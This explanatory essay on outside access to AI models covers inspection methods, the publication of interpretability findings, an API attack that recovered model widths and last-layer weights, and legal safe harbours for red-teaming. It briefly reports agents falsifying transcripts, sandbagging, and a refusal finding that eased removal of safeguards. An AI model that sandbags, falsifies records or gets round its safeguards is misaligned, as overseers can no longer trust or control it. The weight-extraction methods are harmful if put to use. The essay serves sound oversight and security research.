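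The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, in effect giving them a right of entry. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A regulator could presumably withhold approval until it had examined the model, but it would have little power over a model the company never meant to release. The FRONTIER Act would also provide for evaluations, but a power to evaluate doesn't by itself establish whether inspectors may read a model's activations or only send it prompts. The EU needed a separate regulation to specify this.

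### What could go wrong: one case in RUSI's matrix

Companies object to compulsory access mainly because of security. To make this objection more precise, Hurel and colleagues held three workshops and consulted 39 experts in all, then rated how much each type of access adds to each of several risks. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access noticeably helps an attack, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly.

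An evaluator who wanted to rerun Anthropic's probes for test awareness on Claude Mythos 5.2 would need to read the model's internals but not change them.

| Risk | Rating | How it could happen here | Some of the proposed protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | High | Someone copies the weights | Systems that block exports, session logs, staff screening |
| Accidental exposure | High | A badly configured storage folder leaves files open | Secure workspaces, training, a duty to report incidents |
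| Capability reconstruction | Medium | A rival learns enough about the design to imitate it | Access limited to the task, review of queries |
| Safety bypass | Medium | The readings show how to get round a safeguard | Time limits, private reporting of flaws |
| Weaponisation | Medium | An attacker uses the readings to manipulate the model | Vetting, tiered access |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | An attacker logs in as the evaluator | Hardware keys, monitoring for unusual activity |
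| Model manipulation | Not applicable | Reading changes nothing | |
| Access that outlasts the project | Not applicable | | |

The matrix is a useful checklist, but its rating for theft is too broad for this case because it groups reading activations and reading weights as one type of access. An evaluator who receives only probe scores from a company's server never holds the weights, so the risk of theft should be much lower. The matrix also marks lingering access as not applicable, which is odd because an account that nobody closes could go on supplying readings. Hurel and colleagues themselves write that this risk makes threats worse across every type of access.

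If the evaluator also wanted to steer the model, the case would move to the matrix's row for access that can change the internals, and the ratings for manipulation, safety bypass and weaponisation would all rise to high. But the manipulation risk in the matrix is a lasting change that affects later users. Steering ends with the run, and a company can confine retraining to a separate copy that no customer uses.

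The ratings are expert opinion, and the paper calls them indicative. Google funded the paper, which covers only independent evaluators, not regulators. A regulator might be a more attractive target because it could have access to several companies' models at once.

The paper's closest real example is Meta's LLaMA model. In February 2023 Meta gave it to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. The leak is a good argument against handing out copies of the weights, but a much weaker one against letting researchers study a copy that stays where it is.

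### Rooms on the company's premises

The simplest way to keep a model in place is to bring the inspector to it. Charnock and colleagues point to document rooms, escorts and staff screening, which other industries already use. If the machines in the room have no outside connection, an evaluator can't easily carry away files, and an attacker who breaks into the evaluator's own office will find little there. But evaluators can still remember what they saw, and some work with several companies.

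This arrangement suits interviews, confidential records and short experiments. It rules out studies that need the evaluator's own computing cluster, and it makes long projects difficult for anyone who lives far away. Other researchers can't repeat the work unless the company also lets them in. Time on site is limited as well. The investigators at OpenAI learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified transcripts, so a legal right to enter should cover repeat visits.

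### Remote experiments

Researchers can also send the experiment to the model. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which has funding from the US National Science Foundation, already offers this for open models (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, *NNsight and NDIF*, 2024). A researcher writes a short program, for example to run a prompt, save the activations at one layer, add a steering direction at another and record the answer. The software turns the program into a list of operations and sends it to a server that holds the model. The server runs the operations and returns the values the researcher asked to save. Several people can share one loaded copy of the model, because each person's changes affect only their own run.

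For open models, the main benefit is access to hardware. A lack of hardware limited the steering experiments by Heidari and colleagues. Secrecy isn't an issue because the weights are public.

A company with a closed model would need further restrictions, because the returned values can give away the weights. Many steps inside a language model multiply a list of incoming values *x* by a table of weights *W* to produce a list of outgoing values *y*:

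*y = Wx*

Suppose *x* has *n* entries and the server returns *x* and *y* for *n* independent inputs. The researcher can set the inputs side by side as the columns of a square table *X*, do the same with the outputs to make *Y*, and solve for the weights:

*W = YX⁻¹*

Recovering a step with 10,000 incoming values takes 10,000 pairs. The model produces a pair for every piece of text it processes, so in principle one long document could be enough. Someone who repeated this for every step could rebuild much of the model without downloading a weight file.

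The server can prevent this by returning finished results instead of raw values. A probe's score is a single number per prompt, and a thousand scores reveal very little about the weights. The company could also limit how much each user receives. These limits would hardly affect a test of an existing probe. But building a feature dictionary takes an enormous number of activations, so the limits would seriously hinder that work unless the company let users train the dictionary on its server. They would also rule out methods the interface's designers hadn't thought of, which may be the most valuable ones because interpretability is a young field.

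### Computing on secrets

Remote access still lets the company see the evaluator's tests and prepare its model for them. A secure enclave, which is a sealed environment inside a computer's hardware, protects both sides. The company loads its model into the enclave, the evaluator loads the test, and only the results that both agreed to release come out.

Zero-knowledge proofs are another option. They let someone prove mathematically that they carried out a stated calculation correctly, without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. A company could use one to prove that a published probe score came from the model it sells, but not that the probe measures what the company says it does.

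Both methods work best when the parties know in advance what they want to calculate, so they suit a fixed test but not an investigation in which each question depends on the last result. The blue team in the sandbagging game, for example, would have struggled to specify its whole analysis on the first day. Charnock and colleagues add that these tools must handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them widely, and that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. For now, both methods are better suited to checking a narrow claim about a frontier model than to exploring the model.

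### Vetting people, and keeping the logs

Technical barriers matter less if the people with access are careful and honest. Hurel and colleagues recommend screening evaluators' staff and checking an organisation's security before it gets access. The EU's regulation also requires the Commission to assess an expert's security procedures. Such checks could catch evaluators with bad intentions and those with weak password practices, which are a real concern given the theft of METR's key.

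Vetting also excludes people who would do good work. A university group may not have a security officer, and a student may finish a degree before the clearance arrives. Strict rules on nationality or past employers would remove more people from a small field. Whoever does the vetting can use it to keep out critics, so the company being inspected shouldn't have the final say. The EU sensibly lets a provider object to an expert but leaves the decision to the Commission.

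Security and independence conflict most directly over records of what the evaluator does. Hurel and colleagues want sessions logged and queries reviewed, because a thief's requests may look different from a researcher's. But a company would also see from these logs what its inspectors suspect. The EU regulation therefore lets the Commission order a provider to stop logging the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This protects the inspection but removes a good way to notice that someone has stolen an inspector's login. The Commission could avoid the problem by keeping the logs itself, or by giving them to a third party who would alert the company to signs of theft without revealing the tests.

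## Whether to publish interpretability findings

Assessors at a company and inspectors for a regulator must follow disclosure rules. Researchers who discover something about an open model usually have no such rules and can post it online the same day. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, asked whether researchers should always publish such findings. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's computation step by step. They worried that it might improve models' capabilities (what they can do) faster than it improves alignment (whether they do what their makers intend).

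### The case for openness and three routes to stronger models

Hobbhahn and Chan favour publishing by default. Alignment is probably hard enough to need many people, and they can't build on work they never see. Newcomers depend most on public papers because nobody sends them private drafts. Publishing their own work is also the obvious way for them to get noticed. Authors who expect strangers to read their work check it more carefully. Published papers also draw academics into the field, and interpretability suits ordinary scientific conferences better than more speculative safety research does.

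However, they also describe three ways a finding could make models stronger. First, a change that makes a network easier to interpret might also make it more capable. They knew of no such case in 2023, though one redesign had made a network more readable with almost no loss in performance. Second, a finding could give an engineer an idea for a better design. They knew of two examples, both papers inspired by Anthropic's work on a mechanism called the induction head. Third, interpretability tools could speed up ordinary engineering by showing engineers directly whether a model had learned a concept, so they could adjust its training sooner.

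Hobbhahn and Chan took little comfort from there being only two examples in several years of research. They think the tools most useful for alignment will probably also be the most useful for capabilities, so the lack of harm may only have meant that the tools were still weak. They also expect a few findings to have most of the impact. Minor papers that did no harm are therefore poor evidence about the effects of a paper that explains superposition, the way networks pack many concepts into few neurons. They suggest that such a breakthrough could make models far easier to understand and cut their computing needs by a factor of ten.

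They worried less that companies might train their models to pass published tests for deception, or that future models might read about the methods researchers use to inspect them. The second worry looks more serious now than in 2023, since models have begun to recognise benchmarks they are taking.

### The graded procedure, applied to an invented finding

Hobbhahn and Chan recommend matching the audience to the risk. They list four ways to publish, in order of increasing readership:

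| Where the finding goes | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| A private document | A few people whom the authors trust to keep it confidential, usually no newcomers |
| LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites | Anyone, but with an unusually high share of readers who care about alignment |
| A preprint server | Academics, who rarely count blog posts as research |
| A major conference | The largest and most mixed audience |

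Work with a high potential to advance capabilities should start as a private document, while low-risk work can go straight to the widest audience. Under one rough guide, basic insights into how networks function carry the most risk, probes and other detection methods carry less, and another example of a known mechanism carries very little.

Suppose two researchers find out how an open model keeps track of which facts in a long document still matter. A small group of components does nearly all of this tracking, and much of the rest of the network duplicates it. A safety researcher could watch those components to see whether a model had left a relevant fact out of its answer. An engineer could try removing the duplicates to make a model that is cheaper to run.

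The first suggestion is to be cautious by default, because nobody can reliably unpublish a finding. Even if the pair deleted the post, a reader could remember the method and rebuild it. The pair therefore post nothing while they decide whether to publish.

Next they decide whom the finding needs to reach. Most of the benefit for alignment would come from reaching perhaps thirty people who build monitors for long tasks. A conference paper would bring citations and might attract recruits, but Hobbhahn and Chan treat such benefits as vaguer or more personal.

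The pair then weigh the finding itself, which doesn't improve any model directly and would speed up engineering only a little as a tool. But it could easily inspire a new design, since the duplicated work is an obvious target. The monitor is still only an idea, so the engineer could use the finding sooner than the safety researcher could. The pair therefore choose the private document.

Before sending it, they ask someone more experienced. That person might know that companies already remove such duplicates, in which case secrecy would achieve nothing and the pair could publish. If this were their first project and they had no mentor, Hobbhahn and Chan would tell them not to worry much, because beginners are very unlikely to produce anything dangerous.

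The pair now send the document to their thirty readers. The procedure has no rule for when a finding should move from them to a wider audience. It also relies on all thirty to keep secret a finding that could help their careers. At later stages, too, findings can spread further than intended. For example, one of Neel Nanda's interpretability studies spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

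### What the Partnership on AI recommends

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil-society groups, had already worked on the question of timing. Its guidance for researchers describes several kinds of postponed release. For the invented finding, they would work like this:

| Strategy | When the pair would publish |
|---|---|
| Delayed release | Once the monitor works |
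| Staged release | The monitor first, and the rest after seeing how people use it |
| Evented release | When another group is close to the same result |
| Timed release | On a date they announce now |
| Periodic evaluation | Not yet, but they announce a date for reconsidering |

A fixed publication date, brought forward if another group gets close to the same finding, would suit this case best. Waiting for a working monitor could take years, and staged release might fail because a good engineer could work out the withheld part from the published part. Partnership on AI similarly warns of a student who reverse-engineers a system from the parts its makers thought safe to release.

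The pair could lose credit for their discovery if publication is postponed. As one remedy, the organisation is considering publishing a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code computed from the file. Readers can't work out the paper's contents from the code, but the pair can later use it to prove that they had the paper when the hash was published.

The organisation's formal advice is broader. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations:

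- Researchers should state what a paper contributes and why they did the work, what might follow from it, and how much computing power it took.
- They should discuss possible consequences with colleagues throughout a project.
- Research leaders should review risks early, when a team can still change its plans.
- Leaders should commend people who point out possible harms.
- Conferences and journals should make engagement with consequences part of peer review.
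- They should set up a separate process for judging papers by risk.

Reporting computing power shows who else could repeat the work, including people who might misuse it. For interpretability, the most practical advice is to focus on what the new paper adds. A paper on one more known mechanism needs a sentence and a citation, but the hypothetical finding would need a full discussion of what an engineer could now do.

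These recommendations are voluntary, and the organisation reported wide disagreement among researchers, some of whom thought consequences were not their concern. It acknowledged that a list of possible harms might give bad actors ideas, and suggested that authors could submit the list privately. It expected that publishing as openly as possible would be the responsible choice in most cases.

### Does interpretability favour defenders?

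Hobbhahn (2022) had made a more optimistic argument in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*. A technology has a defender's advantage if it helps defenders more than attackers. Better walls have this advantage, unlike research that makes viruses more dangerous.

According to Hobbhahn, interpretability helps safety work more than it helps engineers build stronger models, partly because safety teams can act on findings straight away, for example by shutting down a model that shows signs of deception. An engineer who wants a stronger model still has to invent the improvement. Engineers can also manage without interpretability by trying a change and seeing whether the model's score goes up, but safety researchers can't rely on scores in the same way because a deceptive model might do well on their tests. Safety researchers can also study existing models without first building a more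 dangerous one.

The point about scores has held up well, and Cotra makes much the same objection to alignment tests. The claim that safety teams can act straight away has held up less well. For example, the auditors in the sandbagging game mostly ignored their probes, even when the probes were right.

Hobbhahn acknowledged that some findings, such as a detailed explanation of a single phenomenon, might give defenders almost no advantage. The example was Nanda's work on grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples. Hobbhahn thought the work might eventually help people train models faster, but still considered it right to publish. Nanda replied that the work dealt with toy models, far from the state of the art, and that any effect on capabilities would be too indirect to predict.

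This reply became the main argument against Hobbhahn and Chan's caution. In an opinion they invited for their post, Nanda accepted that researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone build stronger models without helping anyone understand them, but thought that trying to trace every indirect effect would paralyse the field. Nanda also thought the choice of research topic mattered more than the decision to publish, because work that would be harmful to publish is usually not worth doing. A commenter made a similar distinction about nuclear physics. Physicists had a specific reason to withhold certain results on fission, but a general fear that physics might lead to a bomb would not have helped them decide what to publish.

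Another commenter thought it obvious that the best-known work helps people build models. Many university reading lists include publications by Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, and the commenter said that anyone racing to build powerful AI would want to hire him. An opponent answered that teachers choose the publications because they are interesting and well presented. The two discussed a bet on whether a survey of good engineers would put any of Olah's interpretability work among the ten most useful things to read. Such a survey would only partly settle the argument, because engineers can recommend an article that never improved a model.

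Both sides also appeal to the fact that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability. Hobbhahn and Chan argue that most readers of a widely published finding will therefore want stronger models. One commenter concluded instead that publishing is especially valuable, because each result is a large step for such a small field. The number of people in each field matters less than either side suggests, because the effect of publishing depends on how much of each field's work the finding speeds up. Suppose a finding doubles the speed of a tenth of all alignment work and a thousandth of all capability work. Publishing it helps alignment catch up, however many people each field employs. Someone who cares more about the total time left before AI becomes dangerous might still object to any speed-up in capability work.

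### What became of induction heads

The discovery of induction heads is the best-documented case of interpretability influencing the design of later models. An induction head is a mechanism that finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. If a story has mentioned "Doctor Okafor" once, an induction head helps the model write "Okafor" the next time it reaches "Doctor". Anthropic's researchers argued that such mechanisms help explain how models learn from the text in a prompt.

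In December 2022, other researchers presented a design called H3. Most language models use attention, which compares every word of a text with every other, so the work grows as *n*² for a text of *n* words. H3 replaced attention with a state space model, which carries a running summary of the text forward, and its work grows only as *n* log *n*. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the work for attention but only slightly more than doubles it for H3. The H3 paper credited the induction-head research as an inspiration, as did the paper on Hyena, a design that built on H3.

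Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, also credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, and gives two other examples. In 2013, a method for showing what an image classifier responds to helped its inventors build the best classifier at the time. More recently, research on how image models use certain internal tokens led to better image models. Potts uses these examples to answer people who think interpretability is useless, but they also support the view that it is dangerous.

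The induction-head paper influenced H3 and Hyena, but it is hard to judge how much, because nobody knows whether their designers would soon have found the same ideas without it. A new design in a research paper also does not show that the strongest models improved. Companies rarely publish the full designs of those models, so a lack of public examples of such improvements isn't good evidence that there are none.

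Some of the other evidence depends on a very broad definition of interpretability. Potts counts improvements in how models represent word order, which helped them handle longer texts, as interpretability "in a broad sense". *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon and Shovelain, 2023) cites a Google DeepMind study of the best balance between a model's size and other resources. That study led to a stronger model, but the researchers found the balance by comparing whole models, without explaining the computation inside them. If interpretability includes every careful study of neural networks, the case for secrecy applies to most of machine learning. Stephen Casper made a similar point in the opinions on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, adding that many methods for making networks more interpretable reduce their performance.

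### What companies gained in 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence from companies is more direct, because some now use interpretability to train models. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* describes using a probe to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. The probe checks the model's activations for signs that a claim may be wrong, and reinforcement learning uses its readings as rewards, so a separate AI system doesn't have to check every claim. Goodfire says interpretability helped it cut hallucinations by half, and reports no unwanted effects on the model's other behaviour.

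In September 2026 Ai2, the non-profit institute that makes the open Olmo models, described another project with Goodfire. Goodfire predicted how a round of training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and tested fixes that kept the broader gains in capability. Because Ai2 had published its training materials, Goodfire could do this without access to a closed model.

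Goodfire sells this technology, so it has an interest in presenting the results well. But in an essay on its approach, it admits that many attempts to use interpretability in training fail because they work against what the model learns from the data, and the model learns another way to represent the concept researchers tried to remove. This is consistent with Hobbhahn's claim that turning an insight into a stronger model takes further work. Unlike in 2022, there is now a company whose business is doing that work.

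It's hard to say whether fewer hallucinations count as a gain in alignment or in capability. A model that stops inventing facts is safer to rely on, and customers will pay more for it. It may also be better at research, including research on AI. The hypothetical finding was easy to grade because its two uses were separate. Reducing hallucinations serves both purposes at once, and the graded procedure doesn't specify which purpose should determine who gets to see the finding.

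The safety benefits have also become clearer. In August 2025, Potts could not point to a case in which interpretability had clearly made AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the training and instructions, with no publicly known help from interpretability. By December 2026, the Anthropic team described in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) had turned from a long-term effort to understand models fully to immediate safety work. Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour during training and use and to investigate incidents, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning.

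OpenAI seems to have felt a similar need. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches.

Hobbhahn and Chan's prediction that better tools would be more useful for both capabilities and alignment therefore looks right so far. The old argument that interpretability is harmless because it doesn't work is now much weaker. But the companies' accounts don't show that published findings speed up capabilities more than alignment, and Anthropic's reasons for investing in the work are mostly about safety.

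### Misuse and the refusal finding

Acceleration happens when ordinary companies use a finding to build better models, and misuse happens when someone deliberately uses it to cause harm. The two need separate decisions because a result that is useless for building stronger models can still help an attacker. Hobbhahn and Chan's procedure deals almost entirely with acceleration.

A published finding about how language models represent refusal made the safeguards on open models easier to remove. The graded procedure would probably have rated it low-risk, because it explained one narrow behaviour and offered no obvious way to make a model more capable. Researchers who followed the procedure could have submitted the finding directly to a conference.

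Withholding the finding would mainly have delayed attackers with little skill or money. One consideration in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) is whether other people would discover the same thing independently. Somebody else probably would have before long, because open models and the tools for studying them were already public and many groups were using them. Attackers with the weights could also already remove safeguards by retraining the model, so the finding made an existing attack easier.

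The other consideration is whether defenders can use the findings. A developer can't repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so delaying publication would have done little to protect those models. Developers could have used the extra time to strengthen the next model, but only if somebody told them about the problem, which complete secrecy would have prevented.

Software researchers who find a flaw tell the maker first and publish later. Partnership on AI points out that in AI it is often unclear whom to tell. For the finding about refusal, researchers would have had to tell every developer planning to release a model's weights, and it might not have stayed secret for long. Shevlane and Dafoe warn more generally against applying conclusions from software security to AI research. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, but nobody can assume the same of AI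 research.

Publication was also useful for safety, because developers and governments learned from it that a model's refusals give little protection once its weights are public. Anyone deciding whether to release a model with dangerous knowledge needs to know this beforehand.

Withholding the finding would probably have achieved little. The case for withholding ready-made code or altered models is stronger, because they save an unskilled attacker most of the work. Partnership on AI recommends considering each part of a project separately, including the insight, the data, the code and the model. Authors could publish an explanation that other scientists can check, but share the working tools only on request. Vetting the people who ask would take effort, and a skilled attacker could still rebuild the tools.

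### Findings that stay inside companies

Companies can withhold an interpretability result without telling anyone it exists. Partnership on AI noted in 2021 that some companies reviewed their research internally but rarely explained how, so outsiders often couldn't tell how much the companies considered the effects on society. Under the clearest public terms, Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but those terms cover only one contractor's work and aren't a general policy on what OpenAI publishes about its models' internals.

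Sharing a finding only within a small trusted circle works differently inside a company that builds frontier models. The two researchers in the invented case could keep their finding away from engineers, but a company's interpretability team may work near the engineers who build its models. Withholding the result from the public would slow rival companies and outside safety researchers, but the company could still use it to build a stronger model.

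The AI safety researcher Nate Soares proposed a large interpretability community whose members would share results freely with each other, keep them from everyone else, and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post pointed out that Anthropic, then the field's biggest publisher, had made no such promise. The community would have to either exclude Anthropic or admit a company that profits from stronger models. Another participant suspected that pressure to help with capabilities already influenced Anthropic's interpretability team, while others thought the team set its own direction.

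Mckernon and Shovelain suggest restricting who can use the explanations instead. They consider it much safer for humans to understand an AI system than for the system to understand itself, since self-knowledge could help it improve itself. This distinction has become hard to maintain. Anthropic's auditing agents already use interpretability tools to examine other models, and a company that wants to inspect thousands of training runs will need such agents.

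Secrecy also serves commercial interests. Partnership on AI warns that a company might justify a restrictive release policy as responsible publication when it really wants to protect its intellectual property. Outsiders can rarely tell the two motives apart, as with Anthropic's redactions to METR's report. A company could give some evidence of its motive by also keeping a risky finding from its own model builders and by sharing it in confidence with safety researchers elsewhere. If it does neither, its model builders can still use the finding to build stronger models, and fewer people can use it to make those models safe.

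## Studying a closed model without its maker's permission

Outsiders can learn some of what companies keep secret about a closed model by querying it through its public interface and working backwards from the answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this method to recover exact information about the inside of several OpenAI models. Nobody had done this before with a commercial language model. They had OpenAI's approval for the riskiest part of the work. Researchers without approval can lose their accounts, and US law may give companies grounds to sue them.

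### What the team recovered, and for how much

In its last step, a language model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every word it might write next. The length of that list, called the model's width, tends to rise with the model's total size. Carlini and colleagues recovered the widths of five OpenAI models. For two small ones, they also recovered all the weights used in the last step.

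| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Weights of the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | Recovered for $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | Recovered for $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Not attempted (estimated cost $12) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | Not attempted (estimated cost $2,000) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | Not attempted (estimated cost $8,000) |

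The recovered weights matched the originals almost perfectly, except that their columns were scrambled in a way an outsider can't undo. These weights are a small part of a model, and the team saw no immediate practical consequences of learning them and no obvious way to recover a second layer. It was more concerned that later attacks might recover more of the model.

### From discovery to publication

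According to a companion post to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team had known the basic idea behind the attack since 2020 but only realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial models. The team built a working version in November. In December it told every service it knew to be vulnerable, along with several other popular services in case a variant of the attack worked on them.

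The researchers asked OpenAI for permission before extracting any weights from its models. They tested only OpenAI's models because they could get advance permission for no other commercial models. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and Google's PaLM-2 was vulnerable too. OpenAI confirmed that the recovered widths were right, and the researchers then deleted all the data from the attack. They chose not to extract the final-layer weights of the newer models, to keep those weights secure.

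The team gave the companies 90 days' notice before publishing, the usual period in software security. Google then changed its interface, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the team published its paper that month. Both companies restricted requests that combined two optional settings, which made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered one of the settings, so its models weren't vulnerable.

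The paper describes the method and possible defences. It gives the widths of three models because OpenAI had retired them, but omits those of the two GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had independently found the same weakness, and in the same month they published an estimated width of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Carlini and colleagues cite this parallel discovery as a reason for publishing, since attackers could have found the weakness too. It is also a good reason to keep the waiting period short.

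Coordinated disclosure suited this flaw because each company could protect every copy of its model at once by fixing the flaw on its own servers. No company could do this for the open models in the refusal finding.

The repair had drawbacks for honest users. Researchers had used one of the restricted settings to control what a model writes. Finlayson and colleagues also showed that outsiders could use the leaked information to detect certain kinds of model updates or identify which model had produced an output, so closing the leak makes it harder for the public to notice when a company has changed its product.

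This was also an unusually easy case. One author worked at OpenAI, and most of the others worked for a company OpenAI could hardly ignore. A graduate student with the same discovery might not know whom to ask and couldn't count on getting permission. OpenAI's terms at the time forbade customers to try to discover the underlying components of its models, so a student who went ahead without permission would have broken a contract.

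### Contracts and hacking law

The most immediate risk is losing an account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the leading companies' terms prohibited much ordinary safety research, such as jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The companies could close an account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted images. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

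Some researchers responded by choosing tamer topics or by showing their results only to close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, so it can't show how common the problem is. It may understate the problem, because the conversations didn't include people who gave up on such research.

Hacking law is a less likely threat to researchers but a more frightening one. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorisation. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it covers only security. Finding a leak of weights counts as security research, but studying how a closed model represents political opinions probably doesn't, even if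 the work is just as careful.

When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged in court that the newspaper's tests of its models amounted to hacking.

### The Copyright Office's refusal

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law from 1998, prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI, and security groups and academics asked the Office to extend it to research into other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of such research. Software and entertainment groups opposed the exemption, partly because it might also cover Blu-ray players with AI features.

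The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress refused it in October. The Office considered the research important and probably non-infringing, but concluded that the obstacle was the companies' control over accounts and terms of service, not Section 1201, so an exemption from copyright law wouldn't remove it. To support this, the Office quoted Longpre and colleagues, who had written that legal protection alone doesn't prevent account suspensions. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Office, had taken a different view, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

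The refusal partly helped researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that, in the Office's view, three common techniques don't violate Section 1201 on their own: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests. If a company threatens a researcher under Section 1201, the researcher can now cite that analysis. But a court could disagree with it, and it doesn't protect against claims under hacking law or for breach of contract.

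It is also less reassuring for anyone who wants to repeat the experiment by Carlini and colleagues, which recovered one of a model's layers. None of the three techniques extracts a model's weights. The Office doubted that people who use an online chatbot ever gain access to the model itself, but that is harder to argue about someone who has recovered a layer. However, the Office also noted that nobody had settled whether copyright protects AI models at all.

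The U.S. Copyright Office has begun considering the next round of exemptions. Supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027, according to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The Office intends to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions, and the exemption for good-faith security research should remain in force.

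Supporters of an exemption for AI research would need better evidence than they offered in 2024, when they gave no examples of research on AI built into devices. They would have a stronger case if they cited a model that a company ships in encrypted form on a phone. Interpretability researchers would have to break the encryption to read the model's weights, and Section 1201 itself could prevent them from doing so.

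### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two promises to good-faith researchers. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would treat the research as authorised under hacking law, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

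The second is a technical safe harbour, which deals with the problem the Copyright Office said it couldn't solve. The company would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, would offer a transparent appeal, and would restore any account it had wrongly suspended. It would run an access programme with independent review, and could not reject a project because the results might hurt its interests.

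In return, researchers would have to test only the permitted systems, report flaws promptly, and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. If they came across other people's private data, they would have to stop, report it, and delete their copies. The promises wouldn't protect anyone from criminal charges, which only governments can rule out.

The proposal would fit the extraction attack fairly well, since the attack exposed a flaw that the companies wanted to fix. It is less clear that the proposal would protect interpretability research that finds no flaw. The suggested wording covers investigating a system's behaviour, and a researcher who infers a model's architecture out of scientific interest may have nothing to report.

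### Which companies have adopted it

OpenAI acted first, extending its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. In March 2024, Anthropic's and Meta's safe harbours covered only traditional security research, and each company kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. That right undoes much of the protection, because researchers most need protection when the company dislikes their findings.

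A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). It covers researchers who study safety and other unexpected behaviour, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. If a researcher and a company disagree about good faith, HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* documentation directs them to common practice in security research, a fairer test than the company's own opinion. But the standard is voluntary, so it helps only researchers who study a company that has adopted it.

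The forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have programmes that reward people for reporting AI safety flaws. These programmes encourage people to look for problems the company has listed, but they don't necessarily protect someone who looks for other problems.

### Could bad actors claim the same protection?

Longpre and colleagues say protection would depend on what people did, which a court could examine afterwards, so a thief could not gain it just by claiming to be a researcher. The law would deter misuse as much as before, because someone who sold stolen weights or never reported the flaw would not be protected.

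This answers the objection to the legal promise better than the objection to the technical one. A judge can take months to decide whether someone acted in good faith, but a company that sees suspicious queries has to decide that day whether to block the account. If it waits and the user turns out to be stealing the model's weights, it can't get them back.

Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has used a similar arrangement for its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. For work that could expose weights, prior approval seems worth the delay, and Carlini and colleagues asked for it even without such a system. For jailbreaks and tests of bias, where one more researcher's queries add little danger, an appeal after a suspension should be enough.

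The intermediary also matters because companies can refuse permission when the decision is theirs. The extraction team had results to publish only for OpenAI.

### Reporting flaws that several companies share

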